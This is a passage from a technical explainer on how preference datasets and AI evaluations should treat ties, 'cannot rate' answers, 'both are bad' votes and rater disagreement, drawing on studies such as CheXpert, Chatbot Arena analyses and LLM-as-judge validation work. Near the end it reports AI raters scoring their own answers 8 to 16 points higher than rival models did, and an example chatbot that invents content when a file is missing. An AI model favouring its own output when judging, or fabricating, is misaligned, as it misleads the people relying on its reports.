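| The rating software lost an attachment | Restore it | Remove the item |
| Scanning stripped the symbols from a formula | Repair the formula | Remove the item |
| The user never sent the attachment | Tell the raters, who can then judge how the chatbot handled it | Keep it with a "cannot rate" record |
| The answer depends on specialist knowledge | Send it to a specialist | Keep it with a "cannot rate" record |
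| Whether a slur is abusive depends on an unknown author | Look for the context | Keep it with a "cannot rate" record |
| Both responses are too bad to compare | Rate each one separately | Keep it with a "cannot rate" record |
| Raters have no preference between two polite greetings | None needed | Remove the pair, but count it |

The greetings are an exception to the third question. Chatbots will certainly encounter greetings, but this pair is safe to remove because it contains no preference to learn. A pair with one polite greeting and one rude one is ratable and should stay.

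A team can keep an unratable item in the dataset without inventing a label for it. The team can leave the item out of an ordinary reward model's training for now and still use it to measure how often such items occur, or train on it with a method designed for "cannot rate" answers.

Before removing a group of items, the team should compare them with the rest on everything it has recorded, such as topic, language, length and the source of the prompt. It should also pay for a thorough assessment of a random sample of the group, as with the doctors in the example. If the sample resembles the rated items, removal is probably harmless. If it contains many more harmful or incorrect responses, removing the group would leave out something the model needs to learn.

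How much checking is worthwhile depends partly on the share of items removed. Removing 1% of the items can change an overall percentage by at most one point, and removing 10% can change it by up to ten. But the share should be calculated for each group as well as for the whole dataset. In PRIMEAPE, the rejection rate was 10% overall but much higher in Spanish.

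## Modelling ties and "cannot rate" answers instead of dropping them

A team that keeps its ties and "cannot rate" answers has to decide what they mean for the model. Suppose five raters press "I cannot judge this pair" for two summaries of an attachment that nobody sent. Christiano and colleagues would have left the pair out. Doing so assumes that the missing ratings can be ignored, even though such ratings are often missing not at random, and each alternative requires a stronger assumption.

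| Treatment | What the model learns | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | The two responses deserve equal scores | Raters compared them and found no difference |
| Evidence of low quality | Both responses deserve low scores | Raters could judge both and rejected them |
| Fixed extreme score | The response deserves the worst score | An item too bad to rate is as bad as the worst ratable one |
| Separate class | Raters cannot judge items like this | Something in the item shows that it is unratable |
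| Label with the spread of ratings | People disagree about items like this | There are enough ratings to measure disagreement |

Only the separate class is accurate for the two summaries. A tie would pull their scores together even though one summary might be right and the other wrong, and a low score would penalize both for a fault in the data collection.

### Two formulas for ties

The Bradley–Terry formula gives ties no probability of their own. The usual way round this is to count a tie as half a win for each side, as Christiano and colleagues did. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, set out two older formulas that include ties. Both use a response's strength, s, which is e raised to the power of its score. The first comes from the statistician Roger Davidson:

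P(A wins) = s_A / (s_A + s_B + ν√(s_A s_B))

P(B wins) = s_B / (s_A + s_B + ν√(s_A s_B))

P(tie) = ν√(s_A s_B) / (s_A + s_B + ν√(s_A s_B))

The tie parameter, ν, controls how common ties are. Suppose A has strength 4, B has strength 1 and ν is 1. The square root of 4 × 1 is 2, so the denominator is 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. A wins with probability 4/7, B wins with probability 1/7, and they tie with probability 2/7. Without ties, the Bradley–Terry probabilities would be 4/5 and 1/5, so A is four times as likely to win as B under both Davidson's formula and Bradley–Terry.

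The second formula, by Rao and Kupper, assumes that people cannot perceive very small differences and call a tie when the difference falls below a threshold:

P(A wins) = s_A / (s_A + ν s_B)

P(B wins) = s_B / (s_B + ν s_A)

The remaining probability goes to a tie. Here ν = 1 means no ties. With ν = 2, two equally strong responses tie one time in three, as they do in Davidson's formula with ν = 1. If A has strength 4 and B has strength 1, A wins with probability 2/3, B wins with probability 1/9, and they tie with probability 2/9. A now wins six times as often as B, because the threshold removes a larger share of the weaker response's wins.

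Whether dropping ties does any harm depends on the formula. The true score gap in this example is ln(4), or 1.39. The table gives the gap that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model would learn from a very large number of ratings of this pair.

| Treatment of ties | Ties follow Davidson | Ties follow Rao–Kupper |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1.39 | 1.79 |
| Count half a win for each | 0.92 | 1.25 |

Dropping ties is harmless if people behave as Davidson assumed, but it exaggerates the gap if they behave as Rao and Kupper assumed. Under Davidson's assumptions, counting ties as half-wins makes the gap too small. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) proves that ignoring ties can notably bias a reward model's estimates of how strongly people prefer one response, even with unlimited data. But A scores higher than B in every cell of the table, so how ties are handled matters more for the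 size of a preference than for its direction.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, and their votes produce a ranking. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) added four to six parameters to the Bradley–Terry model and tested the extended model on 1.8 million of these votes. The extended model predicted unseen votes better, mostly because it modelled ties, but the ranking barely changed.

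A single tie parameter for all chatbots is too crude, however. When Ameli and colleagues fitted the Davidson and Rao–Kupper formulas to Arena votes, the errors on ties exceeded 10%. Letting the tendency to tie vary between pairs of chatbots cut these errors roughly a hundredfold. Some of that improvement is expected from the extra parameters, but it also suggests that ties depend on more than the difference in strength between two chatbots.

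### Training on ties

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, built both formulas into DPO, which trains a chatbot directly on preference pairs. For their translation experiments, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. In an experiment on summaries, they identified ties from the gaps between an earlier DPO model's scores.

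Ordinary DPO has no way to record a tie, so the researchers labelled the slightly better response in each tied pair as the winner. Adding these pairs made the trained models worse, which supports the common practice of discarding them. The Davidson and Rao–Kupper versions, trained with the tied pairs included, performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone and drifted less from the original model.

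The new versions were also better at recognising ties. In one setting, ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs identified 87% of clear pairs in new data but only 33% of ties. The Rao–Kupper version, trained on both, identified 75% of clear pairs and 72% of ties. This would help a team that needs its reward scores to show when two answers are equally good, but might not help one that only wants the best translations. Because an automatic measure chose the ties, the experiment avoided the main problem with human ties, which is that some raters choose "tie" when they have given up.

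Later work on images and video has mostly continued in this direction. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model often gave tied videos quite different scores, and that a formula accounting for ties brought the gaps close to zero. *SoliReward* (2025) adds ties only between two good videos, which concentrates their scores near the top of the range. It warns that wrongly treating other pairs as ties would make the reward model worse at telling them apart. This precaution is sensible for human ratings too, since a rater faced with two failures may not bother to work out which is worse.

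An overall tie can also hide two opposing preferences, as when one edited image follows the instructions better and the other looks more natural. *EditReward* (2025) turns such a tie into two training pairs with opposite winners, one for each advantage, and reports steadier training and more consistent gains. For a model with a single score, the two pairs have the same effect as counting the tie as half a win for each image, but with twice the weight, so any further benefit has to come from scoring the two qualities separately.

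How ties are handled sometimes makes little difference. *RENEW* (2026) trained models to predict what happens next in mazes and puzzles, using a program that picked the more accurate of two predictions and recorded a tie when their errors were equal. Including the ties as half-wins reduced the final error in some tests and increased it in others. In the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, it cut the error of the simpler training method from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised that of the main method from 0.078 to 0.085. Both changes were within the margin of error. These ties were exact, so the result doesn't show how much harm would come from ties that human raters enter carelessly.

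### Ties that teach a model what to ignore

A team can also construct ties to remove a bias. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, did this for features that happen to go with better responses in the training data but don't make them better. The procedure has three steps:

1. Take the preferred response from an ordinary pair.
2. Change only the irrelevant feature, for example by removing its emojis.
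3. Train on the original and the altered version as a tie, with each equally likely to be the recorded winner.

If the model scores the two versions equally, the tie has no effect. If it scores one higher, the only reason is the irrelevant feature, and training reduces that feature's influence. The strength of this correction is half the hyperbolic tangent of half the score gap, which is 0.23 at a gap of 1 and 0.48 at a gap of 4 (before DPO's scaling factor). The ties with the largest gaps should therefore be the most useful, and a team can find them by running the model on each pair, without further training.

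The researchers tested this on a small Llama model with two tasks. In the first, the model recommended hotels, and details such as the building's age were associated with better hotels in training but worse ones in the test. In the second, the safer of two responses usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. The table gives accuracy after adding 500 ties.

| Task | Ties chosen at random | Ties with the largest score gaps |
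|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On the hotel task, 300 well-chosen ties did better than 750 random ones. This is encouraging for biases that a team already knows about, such as a preference for length. But the researchers could change the irrelevant features cleanly because they had inserted or generated them, and it is much harder to shorten a real answer without making it less useful. Applying the same selection rule to ties from human raters would also be risky, because the rule would select any tie with a large score gap, whether the gap reveals a bias in the model or the rater simply could not judge the pair.

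### Does a draw mean equal strength?

Tie formulas and half-wins both treat a tie as evidence that the two sides are close in strength. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this assumption on three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena: 106,000 on text chatbots, 24,000 on search assistants and 30,000 on chatbots that can interpret images. Ties made up 30% to 40% of the votes in each set.

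The researchers went through the votes in order, using the current ratings to predict a win, loss or draw before each vote and updating the ratings after it. They compared four rating systems, including Elo (used in chess) and an online version of Bradley–Terry. Normally a draw moves the two ratings closer together. In the test condition, the researchers still predicted draws but did not update the ratings after them.

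Ignoring the draws improved prediction accuracy by a relative 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the rating system. On the search assistants, for example, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%, and Bradley–Terry's from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so having fewer updates does not explain the improvement. The improvement also did not come at the expense of draws. When the researchers varied how readily the systems predicted a draw, ignoring draw updates gave the better combination of accuracy on draws and on other votes.

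To find out what draws do indicate, they had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 of the text prompts from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely for prompts with a difficulty of 0 and 35% more likely for those with a subjectivity of 0. Two chatbots asked for the capital of France will probably both be right, however much they differ on harder questions. The gap between the chatbots' ratings had almost no connection with draws, though draws were slightly less common in the tenth of votes with the largest gaps.

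That last result is weaker evidence against tie formulas than it seems. With ν = 1, Davidson's formula predicts draws in 33.3% of votes between equal chatbots, 32.4% when they are 100 Elo points apart and 29.9% when they are 200 points apart. The formula therefore predicts a nearly flat line unless many of the gaps are very large. The improvement in predictions is better evidence, though it is small.

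The draws may also mix two kinds of vote. Chatbot Arena has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad", and the two together made up about 36% of votes in a public log from 2023 and 2024. Tang and colleagues' draws are about as common and probably include both kinds. Two good answers to an easy question and two failures on a hard one would then get the same label, which might explain why difficulty above 0 had no clear effect.

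The finding matters less for reward models than for rankings. Votes in a ranking are used to compare chatbots in general, and two correct answers about the capital of France reveal little about which chatbot is better overall. A reward model scores the two answers themselves, so it should give them equal scores if both are correct and equally clear.

### Both responses are bad

A model trained only with a pairwise loss cannot learn that both responses are poor, because the loss depends only on the difference between their scores. To learn absolute quality, the model needs something else to compare the responses with.

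*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind supplied this for its experimental chatbot Sparrow. Raters could pick the best of several responses or mark all of them as bad. If they marked all of them as bad, the training loss treated the comparison as if the rater had chosen an extra "phantom" response with a score fixed at 0. The probability of choosing the phantom is 1 divided by the sum of 1 and the strengths of the real responses.

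The table shows the effect for two responses with equal scores. (It leaves out an irrelevant response that the team added to each comparison to teach the model to penalise off-topic answers.)

| Score of both responses | Penalty for an ordinary choice between them | Probability of "all bad" | Penalty if the rater marked both bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 6% | 2.76 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 33% | 1.10 |
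| −2 | 0.69 | 79% | 0.24 |

The phantom creates an incentive to lower both scores, which the ordinary penalty doesn't because it is the same in every row. Training with the phantom pushes the scores of rejected responses below zero.

This only works if zero is a meaningful score, so the team added a penalty on the square of the summed scores in each comparison, which keeps scores centred on zero across the data. Zero is therefore the expected average score, and marking responses as bad records them as worse than average. A team whose chatbot rarely gives an acceptable answer would need a different reference point. When every response in a comparison is bad, the penalty pushes their scores towards zero while the phantom pushes them below it, so the penalty has to be fairly weak. Glaese and colleagues report that the "all bad" treatment, together with a second loss about supporting evidence,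 improved the model of raters' preferences.

The same project handled other doubtful answers differently. The team converted a tie between responses into an equal probability for each, and discarded every "unsure" when raters judged whether Sparrow had broken a rule. These choices are consistent, because marking every response as bad is a judgement, unlike answering "unsure".

Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, applied a similar idea to Chatbot Arena. They trained a language model on up to 1.5 million votes to predict how well each of 130 chatbots would do on a given prompt. To use "both are bad" votes, they added an imaginary bad chatbot with a score of 0, which corresponds to a strength of 1. If two real chatbots have strengths of 4 and 1, the chance of a "both are bad" vote is 1 / (1 + 4 + 1), or about 17%. If their strengths are 0.4 and 0.1, it is 1 / (1 +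 0.4 + 0.1), or about 67%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model could not distinguish these two cases, because one chatbot is four times as strong as the other in both.

This treatment would suit NVIDIA's "Neither response is valid" answers, which a team could use to lower both responses' scores instead of discarding the answers or the whole item. The team should not lower scores for "I cannot judge this pair", because raters may choose it when they can't follow a specialist's correct answer, and penalising that answer would teach the chatbot to avoid specialist answers.

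### When the standard moves

Using "both are bad" votes to measure quality assumes that raters keep the same standard. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using the public log of Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Of those votes, 17.0% were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties.

The researchers looked at 1,260,967 votes on pairs of chatbots whose versions did not change, either because the company had published a dated version or because the model's weights were public. Voters did not know which chatbots they were judging. Within a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month on average. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

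Ties stayed at about the same level, so the extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner. When people chose a winner, they chose the stronger chatbot about as often as before. The stronger chatbot's share of these votes fell early in the period, when there were few votes, but showed no trend in 2024.

The prompts, the website or the way companies ran the models might have changed, rather than the voters, so the researchers recalculated the trend in many ways.

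| Comparison | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the content and length of prompts and for follow-up questions | 1.57 |
| Easy English prompts with no follow-up | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
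| The same voter over time | 1.90 |
| The same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 |
| First votes only, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The rise appears in every row. Chen, Zheng and Zhu think these measured changes explain only part of it, and that the rest came from voters becoming harder to satisfy as AI improved. People who started voting later were also stricter from their first vote, perhaps because they had already used better chatbots elsewhere. Across all Arena votes, including those on new models, the share of "both are bad" votes hardly changed, from 19.4% in the first month to 20.6% in the last. Chatbots improved greatly over that time, which suggests that voters' standards rose too.

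The argument works by elimination, so its strength depends on how well the researchers measured the alternatives. The log records features such as language, length and seven tags for difficulty, but not the text of prompts or answers. People may have learned to ask more demanding questions in ways that these features miss. By one calculation, such unrecorded differences would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole rise. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the recorded features explained only about 2% of the variation in votes within a pair, and the calculation depends on an assumption about how much any set of prompt features could explain.

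The comparisons within voters are also limited because the log identifies voters by network address, which several people may share, and only 11,642 votes came from the same address judging the same pair at least a month apart. The data also can't show whether voters raised their standards or became better at noticing faults. Stricter judging is still the most likely explanation for much of the rise, because the rise also occurred on easy prompts and among the same voters.

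This directly affects models with a phantom option. If voters comparing two equally strong chatbots choose "both are bad" 15.5% of the time, the formula gives each chatbot a score of 1.0. If that share rises to 23.3%, each score falls to 0.5, although neither chatbot has changed. A reward model trained on votes from both periods would receive conflicting labels for responses of the same quality.

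A team can correct for this by having raters judge a fixed set of old items in every period. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested the idea on 18 chatbots. For each chatbot, they measured the monthly drift on pairs that did not include it and subtracted that drift from its results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. They also recommend asking separately which response is better and whether each is acceptable, which separates the stable judgement from the drifting one.

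### A fixed score for the worst items

Another method, used by machine translation researchers, is to give a fixed score to items that are too bad to rate normally. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) in which professional translators mark up to five errors in each segment of text, usually a sentence. A minor error generally carries a penalty of 1 point and a major one 5. If a translation is so garbled that the rater can't reliably pick out individual errors, the rater marks the whole segment as a "non-translation", which carries a penalty of 25 points.

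One advantage of the score of 25 is that it stays on the scale, unlike NVIDIA's code of −100. It equals five major errors, the worst result that ordinary marking allows.

A non-translation label can still be an outlier. Suppose two raters each find one major and one minor error in a sentence, for 6 points, and a third calls it a non-translation, for 25. The mean is 12.3, while the median is 6. The third rater may have been right that the sentence is hopeless, but the jump from 6 to 25 reflects a choice of category as well as a judgement of quality. If a model trained with squared error predicts 6, a label of 25 produces a gradient 19 times as large as a label of 7 does.

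These scores can also affect comparisons between systems. If a system averages 2 points on 990 sentences and produces 10 non-translations, its overall mean is 2.23, so 1% of the sentences have raised its error score by more than 10%. That increase is reasonable if those sentences are useless to a reader, but not if the raters used the category because the source text was missing or they didn't understand the subject. A fixed score therefore suits items that are unratable because they are bad, and the team should report the number of these items alongside the mean.

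### Testing the options on chest X-rays

The clearest comparison of these treatments comes from medicine. In *CheXpert* (2019), Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues released 224,316 chest X-rays with 14 findings each labelled present, absent or uncertain. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, so "uncertain" could mean that the radiologist was in doubt, that the report used cautious wording, or that the software could not interpret the sentence.

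The researchers trained models with five treatments of the uncertain labels:

- ignore them;
- count them as absent;
- count them as present;
- train a model without them, then replace each with that model's prediction;
- treat "uncertain" as a third class.

They tested the models on 200 new studies labeled by three radiologists. Each score below is the chance that a model rates a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

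| Condition | Uncertain labels | Ignore | Absent | Present | Model's prediction | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 15.7% | 0.818 | 0.811 | 0.858 | 0.833 | 0.821 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 3.5% | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.854 |
| Consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) | 12.8% | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.937 |
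| Oedema (fluid in the lung tissue) | 6.2% | 0.934 | 0.929 | 0.941 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 5.0% | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.936 |

No single way of handling uncertain labels was best for every condition. Counting them as present gave the highest score for atelectasis and the lowest for consolidation. Irvin and colleagues explain that reports often contain phrases such as "atelectasis versus consolidation", which the software marked as uncertain for both. When radiologists reviewed such cases, many turned out to be atelectasis. An uncertain label therefore tended to mean that the condition was present for atelectasis and absent for consolidation.

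Treating uncertain cases as a separate class worked best for enlarged hearts. Many of these cases were borderline, and learning to recognise them as a group may have helped the model classify the rest. Ignoring them removed the examples closest to the boundary between normal and enlarged hearts.

With only 200 test studies, most of the differences are small enough to be chance. The difference between the best and worst ways of handling uncertain labels was significant only for atelectasis and cardiomegaly. Ignoring uncertain labels was never the best option, but for consolidation it was within 0.001 of the best.

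Chatbot developers could run the same kind of test if they had experts judge a few hundred of the doubtful items. They would then compare treatments separately for each kind of item, such as code or medical advice. Choosing one treatment from the average would be a mistake, because the average across the five conditions would hide the opposite results for atelectasis and consolidation.

For preference pairs, the equivalent of a third class is a model with two outputs. One predicts whether raters can judge the pair, and the other predicts the winner if they can. A "cannot rate" answer then trains only the first output and doesn't affect the scores. This works if the cause is visible in the text, as when a user refers to an attachment that isn't there. If the rating software lost the attachment, the model's input is an ordinary conversation, so it can only learn that such failures happen at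 random.

### Labels that include disagreement

The remaining option is to put the raters' disagreement into the label, most simply with a soft label, which records the share of raters who preferred each response. If three of five people prefer A, the label is 0.6, and training brings the score gap to ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. With a majority label, training would keep widening the gap, as if everyone had agreed. Training on the five votes separately has the same effect as the soft label, so a team that has kept the individual votes needs no new method.

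A soft label is less reliable when it is based on fewer votes. Five raters will split 3–2 in favour of A 31% of the time if people in general are evenly divided, and 20% of the time if 80% of people prefer A. A label of 0.6 on one pair is therefore weak evidence of how divided people are. Over thousands of similar pairs, the errors average out, and the model can learn how divisive that kind of pair tends to be.

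Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried to avoid collecting extra human ratings by asking a language model, Llama 3 70B, to judge each training pair ten times. They used the votes to calculate a margin between 0 and 1. A 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1, an 8–2 vote gives 0.6, and a 5–5 vote gives 0. Training subtracts the margin from the score gap before calculating the penalty, so a pair on which the ten judgements agreed needs a wider gap to get the same penalty as a pair on which they split.

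To test the result, three people looked at 150 pairs and estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each response. The table gives the correlation between their average estimates and the reward model's predictions.

| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | With margins |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with several good answers (106) | 0.572 | 0.626 |
| Prompts with one correct answer (44) | 0.802 | 0.799 |
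| From datasets used in training (100) | 0.734 | 0.749 |
| From other datasets (50) | 0.377 | 0.488 |

The predictions improved where people were most likely to disagree and stayed about the same where there was one right answer. But the test was small, and it compared the model with three people's guesses about public opinion instead of a real vote. The ten judgements also came from one language model, whose answers may vary for reasons unrelated to differences between people. With a margin of 0, the penalty is the ordinary one, so the method still pushes the recorded winner's score above the other's when a pair is evenly split, whereas a soft label of 0.5 would pull the two scores together.

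Other reward models predict a range of ratings for each response. After training on the necklace answer from the first section, such a model should predict a mean near 3.4 and a standard deviation near 2, from which a developer could tell that people disagree about the answer. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, these models were too unreliable for sorting individual items.

Predicting disagreement doesn't solve the problem of unratable items, either. Nearly all the raters who never received the attachment gave its summary a 3, so a model trained on their ratings would learn that people agree the summary is mediocre. It could learn that they couldn't judge it only if they had a "cannot rate" button and the dataset kept those answers.

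Training and testing therefore need different data. Three to five separate votes on each item, with rater codes and "cannot rate" answers stored separately, may be enough for a model to learn general patterns. Testing whether it predicts disagreement on particular items takes many more raters per item. If opinion is evenly split, the standard error of the measured share is 22 percentage points with five raters, 11 with twenty and 5 with a hundred. A team with a fixed budget would probably do best to collect a few votes on most items and a hundred on each item in a small test set.

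## Unratable items in test sets, and what to report

In training, thousands of good labels dilute the effect of a bad one, and a team can choose a loss that limits its influence. A test score usually weights every item equally, so a bad label counts as much as a good one.

Suppose a multiple-choice test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and 50 of them have no defensible answer, although the answer key lists one. Even a perfect model can only guess at those 50, so its expected score is 96.25%. Because guessing involves luck, two models that do equally well on the other 950 questions will differ by at least half a percentage point nearly 30% of the time.

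Removing every doubtful item from a test set can discard items that raters could judge if asked a different question. Suppose the test consists of 1,000 real requests to a chatbot, and in 100 of them the user forgot to attach a file. Raters can't judge whether the answers to those 100 are accurate, but they can judge whether the chatbot pointed out that the file was missing.

| | 900 complete requests | 100 requests with no file | All 1,000 |
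|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 95% | 20% | 87.5% |
| Chatbot B | 92% | 80% | 90.8% |

Chatbot A wins by 3 points if the 100 requests are left out, but B wins by 3.3 points if they are included. Leaving them out makes the test easier than the job and favours A, which makes things up.

### Which questions to keep

For a recent benchmark of knowledge in Urdu, Tabassum and colleagues kept an exam question only if both raters chose the same answer and neither flagged it or answered "unsure". That left 82% of the 17,565 questions.

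They report that raters agreed on 90% of questions, or 0.87 after allowing for the 25% agreement expected from guessing among four options. But they calculated this after removing the flagged, unsure and singly rated questions. Counting all of those as disagreements would give 82% and 0.76. That is the harshest way to count, since both raters may have chosen the same answer to a flagged question.

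The rule can keep unratable questions and remove sound ones. Two people guessing among four options will match a quarter of the time, so some questions that neither rater could answer will have stayed in the test. The 1,611 questions on which raters disagreed probably include many that were sound but difficult, and a specialist could have settled some of these. Removing the difficult questions likely made the test easier than the exams it came from.

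In *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), Harris, Grayson and colleagues at the UK Health Security Agency had a language model write more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions from official public-health guidance, then reviewed a random 800 by hand. From this review, they estimate that about 5.5% of the questions are ambiguous or invalid, with an uncertainty range of 4.1% to 7.3%.

They left the faulty questions in the full test and estimated how well a perfect model could do. In most of these questions, one of the six supposedly wrong options was as good as the official answer. A model that knows the subject would have to guess between the two and would be right about half the time. Since 5.5% of the questions were faulty, the ceiling is 94.5 + 5.5/2, or about 97%. The models they tested averaged 60% on the faulty questions, which roughly fits the expected half.

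OpenAI's GPT-4.5, one of the best models in the 2025 comparison, scored 92.5%. If it got half of the faulty questions wrong, those questions account for 2.75 of the 7.5 percentage points it lost, or more than a third of its apparent errors. A score well above 97% would be suspicious, because the model would have to choose the author's intended answer more often than chance when two answers are equally good.

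Harris and colleagues also scored the reviewed questions with and without the faulty ones. A filter like the Urdu team's would work well with a hand check. The filter reduces the number of faulty questions, and checking a few hundred of the remaining questions by hand would show how many are still faulty.

### AI raters that may abstain

Open questions have no answer key to match against, so someone has to mark each answer. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, collected answers from five AI models to 3,800 questions based on medical students' flashcards. Ten physicians marked the answers correct or incorrect, with a reference answer for guidance, and could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge. All ten marked the answers to the same 200 questions. For each remaining question, two physicians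 marked the answers, and the tenth physician added a rating when those two produced no majority.

The label for each answer was the majority verdict among physicians who gave one. If the second physician abstained, this rule seems to let a single verdict decide the label. Only 374 of 19,000 answers (2%) had no label. Depending on which model had answered, 1% to 2% of answers to the easiest questions were unlabeled, compared with 2% to 9% for the hardest. Leaving out the unlabeled answers therefore makes the test slightly easier.

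The researchers then had nine AI models mark the same answers, with the same option to abstain. The table gives abstention rates for the physicians and five of the models, along with each rater's agreement with the physicians' consensus on the 200 shared questions. (For the physicians, this is each one's agreement with the other nine, on average.)

| Rater | Abstained, easiest questions | Abstained, hardest questions | Kappa |
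|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median rate) | 2.7% | 13.7% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.9% | 3.6% | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.3% | 7.5% | 0.33 |

Physicians abstained about five times as often on the hardest questions as on the easiest. Seven of the nine AI raters abstained on at most 0.51% of all answers, and two of the strongest never did. The other two were the least accurate and abstained almost as often on easy questions as on hard ones, so their abstentions don't reliably indicate which answers are hard to judge.

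A low abstention rate isn't necessarily a fault. A neurologist may have good reason to abstain on a question about skin disease, while a language model may know enough about both subjects. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the consensus almost as well as a typical physician did.

That comparison slightly favours the physicians, because the agreement scores leave out abstentions. Suppose a physician abstains on the 10 hardest of 100 answers and matches the consensus on 92% of the other 90, for a score of 92%. An AI rater that does equally well on those 90 and gets 60% of the 10 hardest right will score 88.8%. To find out whether the AI raters were right not to abstain, a team would need specialists to check the answers the physicians declined to mark.

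The instructions may also have discouraged abstaining. Philipp and colleagues reserved "abstain" for raters without the necessary expertise, but they told each model in the prompt it was an expert medical evaluator. A simple test would be to remove something essential, such as the question, from some items and count how often the AI rater still gives a verdict.

It would also be unwise to let a model score its own answers. Four of the five AI raters that had also answered the questions scored their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points higher than models from other families did.

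### How forced choice can favour the wrong AI judge

Before using an AI judge, a team usually checks how often it agrees with human labels. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) found in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this check becomes unreliable when more than one rating is reasonable. They explain that people and AI judges may have the same view of an item but resolve their doubts differently when they have to pick one answer.

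Suppose a company wants to block a chatbot's response if at least half of people think "toxic" reasonably describes it. For one borderline response, 30% of raters think only "toxic" is reasonable, 40% think only "not toxic" is reasonable, and 30% would accept either. Under forced choice, everyone in the last group gives the chatbot the benefit of the doubt and answers "not toxic".

To choose between two AI judges, the company runs each many times on this response. Judge A has the same uncertainty as people, but always answers "toxic" when it would accept either label. Judge B never accepts both labels.

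| | Only "toxic" | Either | Only "not toxic" | Answers "toxic" under forced choice | Accepts "toxic" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Judge A | 30% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Judge B | 30% | 0% | 70% | 30% | 30% |

Under forced choice, B matches people exactly, while A's majority answer is the opposite of theirs. But 60% of people accept "toxic" as a rating, so the company should block the response, which A would do and B would not.

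More forced-choice ratings would not show whether the 30% came from people who have no doubts or from a population in which everyone who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". A response set, which records every option a rater considers reasonable, distinguishes these cases.

The company can also repair existing data by asking for both kinds of rating on a small sample. In the example, it would learn that 30 of every 70 people (about 43%) who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". Adding 43% of the 70% to the 30% who answered "toxic" gives the correct figure, 60%. This works if the sampled people and items are like the rest.

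Guerdan and colleagues tested these ideas on 11 real rating tasks with nine commercial language models as judges. The tasks covered qualities such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. Choosing a judge by its agreement with forced-choice ratings led to one that performed up to 31% worse than the judge chosen by response sets. (The first version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, gave 34%, from a smaller experiment with five judges and one toxicity dataset.)

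A later draft, with eight judges, gives more detail about the method:

1. Run each judge ten times per item in both formats, to measure its forced choices and its response sets.
2. Take people's forced choices from existing datasets, and assume various rates at which those who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one.
3. Choose the judge that agrees best with people, according to each of several measures.
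4. Compare that judge with the best one available for two practical jobs, which are deciding what to block and estimating how common a quality is.

When both answers seemed acceptable, the judges differed widely in which one they gave. In rating whether summaries were fluent, judges would also have accepted the positive answer in about 10% to 53% of the cases where they gave the negative one, depending on the judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked best by one forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

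Response sets gave better choices at every assumed rate. For each option, the measure takes the difference between the share of people who accept it and the share of the judge's runs that accept it, then averages the squared differences across options. In the toxicity example, A has no error on either option, while B is off by 30 points on "toxic". Converting the forced choices with a sample of just 100 paired ratings worked almost as well.

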